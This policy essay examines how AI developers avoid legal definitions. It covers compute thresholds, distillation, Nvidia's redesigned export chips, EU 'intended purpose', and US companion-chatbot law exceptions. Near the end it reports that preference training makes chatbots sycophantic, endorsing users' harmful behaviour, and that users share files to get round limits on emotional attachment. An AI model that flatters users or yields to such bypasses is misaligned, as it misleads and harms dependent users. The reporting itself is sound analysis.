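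Suppose a student model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a teacher model with 2 trillion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's text adds 4 × 10²⁴. The total of 5.8 × 10²⁴ is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer had the teacher generate ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. Publishing all the data would reduce the count to 1.8 × 10²⁴ without changing what the student learns, but rivals could then train on the data too.

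The Commission partly limits this by treating everything that a provider develops from its own large training run as one model. If a company distils its own flagship model, the smaller version may therefore still be covered. Another company's model trained on the flagship's answers would be easier to miss. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. Legislators later rewrote much of the act to follow California's law.

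A model can also improve after training. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A 500-billion-parameter model uses about 10¹² operations per token. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a hard question instead of a 200-token reply, it uses a hundred times as much compute, none of which counts as training.

### When a company changes someone else's model

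A law that counts compute also needs a rule for further training of a finished model. In the EU, the original provider adds the compute from further training to the model's existing total. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

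For the model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 2 × 10²⁵, so a company could modify it using nearly twice the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and still fall below the indicator. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach it. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

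Turning a general assistant into a companion takes little or no extra training compute. Training the same model further on 100 million tokens of affectionate dialogue would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/200,000 of the original compute. Instructing the model to act as a devoted girlfriend takes no further training.

California counts the operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the total for the original run. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 2 × 10²⁵ on later reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It would have covered an original model only if training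 cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Chips built to fit under a threshold

The closest parallel to a designer drug in AI is a computer chip. Nvidia could design the A800 and H800 to stay within the American limits on exports to China because the October 2022 rule defined restricted chips by numerical thresholds.

The definition covered only chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. The second condition was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100's speed was exactly 600. Nvidia therefore only needed to get below one threshold. It cut the A800's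 connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the processing score unchanged. The H800 was a version of the faster H100 with the same kind of cut.

| Date | US rule for China | Nvidia's chip | Relevant figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence if score is 4,800 or more and connection speed is 600 GB/s or more | A800, H800 | Connection speed of 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Licence if score is 4,800 or more, or lower with high density | H20 | Score of 2,368, density of 2.9 |
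| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and chips matching its memory or connection speed | H20 | Memory speed of 4,000 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing if score is below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | Score of about 15,800, memory speed of 4,800 GB/s |

In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies getting round the limit by linking many small, efficient chips. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, and one scoring 1,600 or more needed one if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 in the first rule, and had a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 in the second.

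The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training calculations, but its memory was faster, and the 2023 rule did not cover memory. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so the H20 was good at this work. Demand for it grew quickly once developers began selling models that reason at length. American officials moved to restrict the H20 in April 2025, this time citing memory speed.

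The redesigned chips still allowed much of what the government wanted to prevent. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers worked around the slower connections by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, so part of the burden of the redesign fell on the buyer. The government took 12 months to respond to the A800 and 18 to the H20, roughly as long as American officials took to respond to new synthetic cannabinoids.

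That cycle stopped for political reasons. In July 2025 the administration promised to license the H20 after all, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The January 2026 rule allowed officials to consider those sales case by case. The H200's score is more than six times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked nine months before that rule.

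### "Intended purpose" in European law

The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend mostly on purpose. The Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended Act, the evidence for this is what the provider itself writes in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

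The wording comes from European product law, and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a very similar definition. It suits product law because a manufacturer must test a product before selling it and cannot test it for every use a customer might invent. The manufacturer and the inspector can use the stated purpose to decide which tests to run.

A dispute over medical devices also shows how much control a definition based on intended purpose gives the maker. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold equipment that records electrical activity in the brain and said it was not meant for medical diagnosis. A competitor, Brain Products, argued the equipment needed certification as a medical device anyway. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The makers of two identical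 machines could therefore have different legal duties because they described the machines differently.

The office assistant that comforts a divorced customer would not be high-risk for doing so, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the provider never named it as a purpose. The assistant would probably not count as an *emotion recognition system* either, because the Act limits that category to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and this one infers grief from typed words. A voice version might qualify, but only if recognising emotion is one of its purposes.

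The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. But foreseeable misuse does not itself make a system high-risk, so a provider whose stated purpose keeps its system out of that category does not have to plan for it under these rules.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

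*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the definition of an AI system or the 10²⁵ threshold. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models.

One amendment gave purpose more weight. Some AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of a product, such as a machine. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the recitals let the provider decide that purpose. The legislators also kept a test based on effects, under which a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider states.

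Another EU amendment moved further away from purpose. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, capabilities or features make that result "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". The second condition can cover a general-purpose image generator whose maker never intended this use.

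A provider can escape that second route by adding safeguards that reliably prevent the images and by correcting misuse when people report it. Avoiding the ban therefore takes much the same work as complying with it. But the outcome is uncertain, because a regulator must decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and users will keep looking for ways around them.

### How American regulators infer intended use

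The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also classifies many products by their intended use, but it can look beyond the label. Under its regulations, intended use means the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer this intent from advertising, statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

A seller's claims alone can make a product a drug or a medical device. In 1969 a federal appeals court held that Sudden Change, a wrinkle lotion made from water and a protein from cattle, was a drug because its maker advertised it as a "face lift without surgery". The same lotion sold with modest claims about smoother-looking skin would have been a cosmetic. By the same reasoning, a chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, while one sold to help people relax generally isn't, even if depressed people use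 both.

In 1996 the FDA tried to infer intent without any such claims. Cigarette companies did not advertise nicotine as a drug, but the agency argued that they intended its effects on the body. It pointed to effects that any maker could foresee, the way most smokers used cigarettes, and internal company documents about controlling nicotine levels. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's authority over tobacco because of other laws Congress had passed, without deciding whether the evidence of intent was sufficient. Congress gave the agency power over tobacco products in 2009 through a statute that names them specifically.

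The FDA has since limited how much it will infer from customers' behaviour. Under a 2021 rule, an approved drug or device does not gain a new intended use solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe it for that use. If chatbot regulators followed the same principle, a developer's knowledge that some users treat its assistant as a friend would not by itself make the assistant a companion. Officials would need other evidence, such as advertising about friendship, a feature that makes sense only for companionship, or internal targets for users' emotional attachment.

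### The case for a crude filter

Structure tests are easy to criticise because they measure the wrong thing. Their defenders mostly accept this, but argue that a compute threshold is an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The main advantage of defining a system by its training compute is that a developer can estimate the compute before a large training run, because it has to reserve thousands of chips in advance. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, or observe how the public uses it until after release. A regulator that wants security in place before there is a model to steal therefore has few other facts to rely on.

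Compute can also be measured fairly objectively. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, then check the result against invoices and data-centre records. Two auditors might disagree by 20%, but they would not have to interpret a vague term such as "social needs". The threshold also spares small companies the expense of proving that their models are harmless. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 includes the argument that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

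A threshold's errors do less harm when someone can correct them. In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model that the threshold missed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general make similar corrections by adjusting which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power. The final version has the state's technology department send the legislature recommendations each year, so a bad threshold stays in place until legislators act.

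The EU has been slow to update its threshold, although the Act tells the Commission to do so as technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was becoming over-inclusive, as the 1991 definition of a supercomputer had, because training runs of that size were no longer exceptional. Better algorithms were also making it under-inclusive, and raising the figure would worsen that problem while making the threshold less over-inclusive.

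Even an up-to-date compute threshold is a weak filter for companion chatbots, because keeping a lonely person company doesn't take a model near the frontier, though designing a pathogen may. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold, and the model can hold an affectionate conversation while running on a good laptop.

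## How have developers stayed outside the definitions?

A company can stay outside a legal definition by influencing the wording, describing its product differently, changing the product, or deciding for itself that the law doesn't apply. Public records show AI companies lobbying over chatbot definitions and closing products to minors, but seldom show why. Other methods appear only in critics' allegations or in predictions by lawyers and scholars. Most American chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so companies have had little reason yet to redesign products around them.

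### An exception for chatbots inside other products

A company that gets a suitable exception into a law doesn't need to change anything else. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's new law, but five added an exception for chatbots inside another service.

The Idaho Legislature enacted the exception in its *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which covers publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Act excludes any feature of another app, website or program "that is not a conversational AI service". That last phrase could describe either the feature or the program around it. If it describes the feature, the exception exempts nothing, because the Act never covered features that aren't conversational AI services. A court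 would probably read the phrase as describing the program.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) has the same exception. Transformer had expected Nebraska's original chatbot bill to die in committee, but legislators put nearly the same text into a bill on farmers' data, which the governor signed in April.

| Bill | Exception in March 2026? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Became law with the exception |
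| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Became law with the exception, as part of LB 525 |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | House removed it, a Senate committee added a narrower one, governor signed the bill |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Became law with a narrower definition, limited to systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Became law without it |

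Colorado's bill changed the most. As introduced, it had the same exception as Idaho's. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it on 20 April, did not include it. On 5 May the Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* restored the exception in a narrower form that did not cover social media features or products designed to "simulate emotional companionship". The full Senate adopted four more amendments before the governor signed the bill on 29 May, according to the Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

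Removing the exception does not guarantee that a law covers the large companies. Whiteboard Advisors (2026), an education consultancy, wrote that Georgia's bill put Meta and Google "squarely in scope" because it had no such exception. But *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Georgia among five states that cover only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship through the three behaviours in New York's 2025 law. An assistant that never asks unprompted questions about emotions may therefore be outside Georgia's law, wherever users find it.

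### Which assistants does the exception exempt?

Under Idaho and Nebraska's wording, the same chatbot can be covered in one place and exempt in another. The table applies that wording and the Colorado committee's to some familiar products.

| Where the user finds the chatbot | Idaho and Nebraska | Colorado committee's wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in its own app | Covered | Covered |
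| Character.AI's app | Covered | Covered |
| Meta AI inside Instagram | Exempt | Covered |
| Gemini inside Gmail | Exempt | Exempt, unless designed for companionship |
| Gemini as a phone's voice assistant | Probably exempt | Exempt only if it cannot produce sexual content or encourage talk of suicide |

Idaho's law would apply if the divorced customer from the opening example confided in Gemini through its own app, but not if the customer typed the same words into Gemini's side panel in Gmail, because Gmail is an email program.

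The exception therefore exempts only part of the leading assistants' use, since all of them also have their own apps. Meta and Google gain much more from it than OpenAI or Anthropic. People mostly open ChatGPT directly, whereas Meta has built its assistant into Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Some of the exempt products are clearly companions. Meta has let users create AI characters and chat with them inside its social apps. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Nebraska's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play between an adult and a minor, but that duty would not apply to a character inside Instagram.

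The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests. Once engineers have built a crisis message for the Gemini app, adding it to Gmail takes little work, and a company may prefer to use the same safeguards in all its products. The exception would then mainly protect the company from penalties when the safeguards fail.

Idaho's other exceptions could also exempt many systems. One is for a "voice-activated virtual assistant for a consumer electronic device", which could include a voice assistant on a phone. Colorado's House limited its version to voice assistants that could not produce sexually explicit material or "maintain" dialogue about suicide. The Senate committee changed "maintain" to "encourage", which makes sense because an assistant that gives a suicidal user a helpline number and keeps talking is arguably maintaining such a dialogue.

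Idaho also exempts products open only to people "who have entered into a commercial agreement" or similar arrangement with the operator. The legislators probably meant corporate customers, since the same clause mentions enterprise contracts. Still, the maker of a virtual-girlfriend app that admits only paying subscribers could argue that every user has entered into a commercial agreement. This is a prediction, and a court might reject the argument as contrary to the law's purpose.

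A law's definition of the people it protects can also narrow its reach. Under Idaho's Act, a user counts as a minor only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is under 18, so a fifteen-year-old whose age the operator has not identified does not count. Nebraska limits most of its protections for children to those with accounts. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that such provisions were a "technical loophole". Colorado instead requires operators to use reasonable methods to estimate users' ages.

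### How much of this was Google's work?

Google has supported several of these bills. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative among the supporters and names no opponents. A committee report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) and a later one, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26*, record Google's support for that state's bill. Transformer found that Google also backed Arizona's bill and that a Google representative suggested changes to the text of Hawaii's bill at a hearing on 18 March.

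Google's authorship is harder to establish. Transformer inferred from the bills' similar wording that someone had coordinated them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, alleged that lobbyists supply "full bill text and amendments" and use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. McQue's investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, attributes the drafting to Google in its headline. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exceptions or Google's role.

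As introduced, the Nebraska and Colorado bills began with the same two exceptions, in the same order and in almost the same words. This is good evidence of copying from a common source, but it doesn't identify the original author.

Giving legislators a draft is also ordinary lobbying, and the other side does it too. More than seventy organisations have endorsed the Consumer Federation of America's model law, *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. Bills can also become narrower during bargaining. California's SB 243 narrowed considerably during drafting and lost support as it did, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

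Google supported Hawaii's bill, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association opposed it. NetChoice, another trade group, objected to "vague standards" and to heavy reporting duties and penalties, which it said would burden smaller companies most, in its *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026). Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, which counts Google and OpenAI as members, told Transformer that companies could not verify that a user was a minor without invading privacy. Bagchi had not seen a model bill, but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in each provision.

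Those objections concern other parts of the bills. A reasonable argument for the exception is that a photo editor with a small help box should not have to adopt a suicide protocol and report to the state every year. Colorado's committee dealt with this concern while still covering chatbots on social media, so the argument does not justify wording as broad as Idaho's.

Groups concerned with children testified on both sides of Colorado's bill, so supporting one of these bills did not prove that a group worked for the industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) shows that Mothers Against Media Addiction and the National Parents Union testified against the bill on 5 May, while the Colorado PTA and an alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs testified for it.

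Nebraska's law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company uses the model to build a chatbot that breaks the law. Eichen and Leong found similar provisions in Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa. A developer could therefore earn money from every conversation on a companion app without having the operator's duties. One argument for this protection is that the operator chooses the character's personality and sees who is using the app. But the developer may be the only company able to change how the underlying model responds.

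### Changing the description

Developers can change how they describe a product, which is cheaper than lobbying. Earkick, a mental health app, described its chatbot on its website as an "empathetic AI counselor". In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the company had changed this to "chatbot for self care", after several states had begun to restrict AI therapy. The connection to those restrictions is an inference from the timing.

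The company had earlier adopted the language of therapy partly so that people searching for therapy would find the app, so it might lose some customers by dropping that language. In the inequality for avoidance, R + L < C, the redesign cost R is close to zero when a company only edits a website, but the lost profit L may not be.

Terms of service can serve a similar purpose. In November 2025 OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old partly by blaming "unintended use" of ChatGPT and citing terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. OpenAI was defending itself against liability, not disputing the scope of a chatbot law. The same terms could still be useful evidence under a purpose test, because they record what the company says the product is for.

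Character.AI displayed a reminder in its chats that everything its characters said was made up. Yet the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters on the platform that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Those claims contradicted the reminder, so a law has to specify which of the two counts.

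Nebraska's law prohibits operators from causing a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care, but only if they do so "knowingly and intentionally". If a user creates a character called "Psychologist" and the character claims to have a licence, the operator can argue that it never programmed that claim. The House version of Colorado's bill was stricter. It also applied to reckless conduct and covered statements in the service's "advertising, interface, or outputs", so a careful disclaimer would not excuse what the chatbot said.

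How much a developer's description of its product helps it avoid regulation depends on the definition. Idaho exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for business customers, which makes marketing part of the test. California's definition is based on what a chatbot can do, so denying that it is a companion helps only if an exception applies. Courts can also disregard a false description, as American juries did with powders labelled "not for human consumption".

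### Changing the product

Nvidia's redesigned chips are a well-documented case of changing an AI product to fit a legal limit. For chatbots, removing a defining feature is still mostly a prediction. Eichen and Leong expect the requirement that a chatbot ask unprompted emotional questions to be the main limit on the scope of the laws in Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island. An operator could remove those questions and keep the chatbot's memory, affectionate manner and long personal conversations. A user who starts the conversation every night would hardly notice. But if the questions were what kept bringing a user back, removing them would do some good even if the operator only wanted to avoid the law.

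Character.AI made a bigger change by closing open-ended chat to minors. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to it by 25 November and be limited to two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. California's governor had signed SB 243 about two weeks before the announcement. The day before it, US senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions.

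The company had other reasons to act, as it was facing several lawsuits. One from 2024 alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026 and that Meta closed its chatbots to minors. Meta's restriction, announced the same month, applied to its AI characters and left its general assistant available to teenagers.

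A companion app that closes to minors still meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Character.AI still has to meet California's requirements for adult users, such as having a protocol for suicidal users, but the duties specific to children largely no longer apply. If teenagers do stop using the product, the result is close to what supporters of a ban wanted. California's vetoed AB 1064 would have pushed companies towards the same result.

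The outcome would be worse if many teenagers stayed by giving a false age. California's duties to minors apply only when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor. A fifteen-year-old who passes as an adult would therefore get the adult product, without the break reminders and limits on sexual content that the law requires for known minors. Whether closing the product to minors protects them or just makes them harder to identify depends largely on the quality of the age check. Even with a perfect check, some teenagers might take the same conversations to a general-purpose assistant. Character.AI would then have complied fully, but the harm might continue on a product that is not sold as a companion.

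The restriction may not last either. Character.AI's parent company went bankrupt, and in October 2026 forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. They called the company's limits on minors' access incomplete and warned that a buyer could circumvent or reverse them. That the limits are incomplete is an allegation, but the company adopted them voluntarily, so a new owner could drop them, which it could not lawfully do if a statute required them.

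### Deciding that the law does not apply

Some laws leave a company to judge whether it is covered, based on facts that outsiders cannot see. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied example. It applies to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the software each year for race and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

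The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, the law covers an automated score that has 40% of the weight in an employer's decisions if an interview and a work sample have 30% each. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, the law no longer covers the same tool, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Applicants cannot tell from a rejection email which weights the employer used.

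In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software was outside the definition, or might have ignored its duties. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

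The published audits may also be an unrepresentative sample. They report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above it. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to conclude that its tool was not covered.

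New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The audit strengthens the evidence that employers weren't complying, but it doesn't show how many had deliberately changed their hiring process to escape the definition.

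Companies can also lobby for this kind of discretion. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, suggest that this wording could let Workday argue that its own systems aren't covered. An employer could give an automated score the most weight, as in the example above, and still say that no single factor controlled the outcome.

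### Predictions about the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues set out to find weak points in the EU's AI Act before companies exploit them. Like Wu, they call such exploitation "avoision", and they include only conduct that makes economic sense for the company. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Companies therefore have a strong reason to avoid the requirements without openly breaking them.

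They sort the methods into three tiers according to how much of the AI Act a company escapes. They acknowledge that little avoision under the Act had been documented when they wrote, so they rely heavily on examples from other laws. For the first tier, escaping the Act altogether, they cite seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to alter crops after the EU began regulating genetic modification. The new crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

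An AI company might try to get outside the Act by having an employee formally make the decisions its software recommends, which Yew and colleagues call a human "veneer". The company could then argue that the system has no real autonomy and doesn't run entirely on machines. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, so the employee may approve nearly every recommendation and the harm would continue. The legal argument looks weak, though, because the Act lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system and the European Commission's guidelines require very little autonomy.

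The second tier is the use of exemptions. The Act excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption does not clearly rule out commercial research. A company could label a project as research, keep the findings private, and later let its data or models "leak" into a product. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption from international limits on whaling, under which it killed about 330 whales a year. The comparison is limited because an AI company that puts the resulting system on the market can no longer say that research is its sole purpose, so the exemption is more useful for hiding how a product was developed than for selling it.

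In the third tier, a company accepts that the Act applies but tries to get into a category with lighter duties. A developer could present a product for schools as a general-purpose model with education as one of its many uses, because general-purpose models have fewer requirements than high-risk systems. Yew and colleagues think this may already be happening, since companies have offered general-purpose models to schools. But those offers alone aren't evidence of avoidance, because a model that can tutor, write code and translate really is general-purpose.

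The Act also treats only some educational uses as high-risk, such as deciding admissions and marking students' work. A tutoring assistant may be outside that category however its developer describes it. The description matters more for marking, because a developer that advertises its assistant as an exam marker has stated a high-risk purpose. If the developer's materials do not mention marking but a school uses the assistant for it, the school may have changed the intended purpose. The Act can then treat the school as the provider, with the duties that the developer avoided.

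## Why do general-purpose models act like companions if nobody designed them to?

A legal definition based on purpose excludes a chatbot whose developer did not intend it to be a companion, and developers of general-purpose models often say they had no such intention. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, states that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection". Some people become attached to it anyway, as others do to ChatGPT and Gemini. Whether "not designed" is a fair answer depends on how a model comes to act like a companion, and on what its developer does after noticing.

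### How a text predictor comes to sound like a friend

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a passage, adjusting it over trillions of words to make the real next word more likely. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection note that the text typically comes from across the internet, including news, science fiction and Reddit threads. Much of it is people talking to each other. To predict the next message between a grieving woman and her oldest friend, the model has to learn how friends talk. It can then continue the friend's side of a conversation as readily as a lawyer's or a bully's. Developers use this text to make the model fluent and knowledgeable, so its ability to sound like a friend is a side effect.

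The next stage makes some ways of talking much more common than others. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised version of this method, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(score difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

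Suppose raters prefer a warm reply to an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that the model gave the two replies equally often before tuning, and that β is 0.1. Tuning then raises the odds of a warm reply from 1 to about e², or 7.4, so the model gives it 88% of the time, even though few raters would notice so slight a preference in themselves.

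Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, can enter the same way, because people tend to rate agreement highly. The committee's staff cite a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than ordinary people's answers did. Users also came to trust sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it more. The developer chooses to train on ratings but probably doesn't intend the flattery. Even so, a company that judges new versions by how often users return will tend to keep it.

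Developers also give their models a personality on purpose. In 2024 Anthropic described how it trained Claude's character. Staff wrote a list of traits, the model produced replies that fitted them and ranked those replies, and the company trained it on the rankings. One trait was wanting a warm relationship with users while also believing that they shouldn't see that relationship as more than it is. The warmth was therefore a design choice, and the caution suggests that Anthropic expected some users to become attached.

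Memory is the clearest design choice, because a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it and it retains nothing between conversations by itself. To make it seem to remember, the operator's software saves notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the text the model reads before it answers. This saves a programmer from explaining the same project every morning, but the same feature also lets an assistant built for office work ask a customer about last week's custody hearing.

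Users also design companions themselves, sometimes with considerable skill, using the tools that developers provide. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members who discuss relationships with AI partners. Members correct a chatbot when a reply sounds "too sterile" and praise it when the tone is right. Some ask it to describe its own style, then paste the description into the custom instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. One member called this "voice DNA". It lets people recreate a partner's manner after the chat history disappears or the developer changes the model. Experienced members also share files meant to get round the developer's limits on emotional attachment.

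### How often it happens

Anthropic used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations from its free and individual paid accounts. The tool classed 131,484 (2.9%) as emotional, a category that included relationship advice, coaching and counselling. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, which the company attributed to training Claude to discourage it. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that.

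These percentages count conversations, and Anthropic did not analyse individual users. If 0.5% of 5,000 conversations are companionship, they could come from one user confiding on 25 nights or 25 users confiding once each. The difference matters a great deal to a lawmaker worried about dependence. The study also covered only adults' text conversations and excluded story-writing and short roleplays, so it may have missed some people who conduct a relationship as fiction.

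In 2026 Anthropic analysed another million conversations and found that about 6% asked for personal advice. According to the University of Michigan, 27% of these concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The new figure includes people asking whether to take a job offer, who might not have been counted in the 2025 figure, so comparing the two doesn't show that emotional use has doubled.

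For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence, and the chatbot calling a user "honey". Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode.

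The same team ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with a neutral or more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People who used it more tended to report more loneliness and dependence and less contact with others. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time people spent, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems. Lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence, so a rule aimed only at intimate talk could miss some of the people most at risk.

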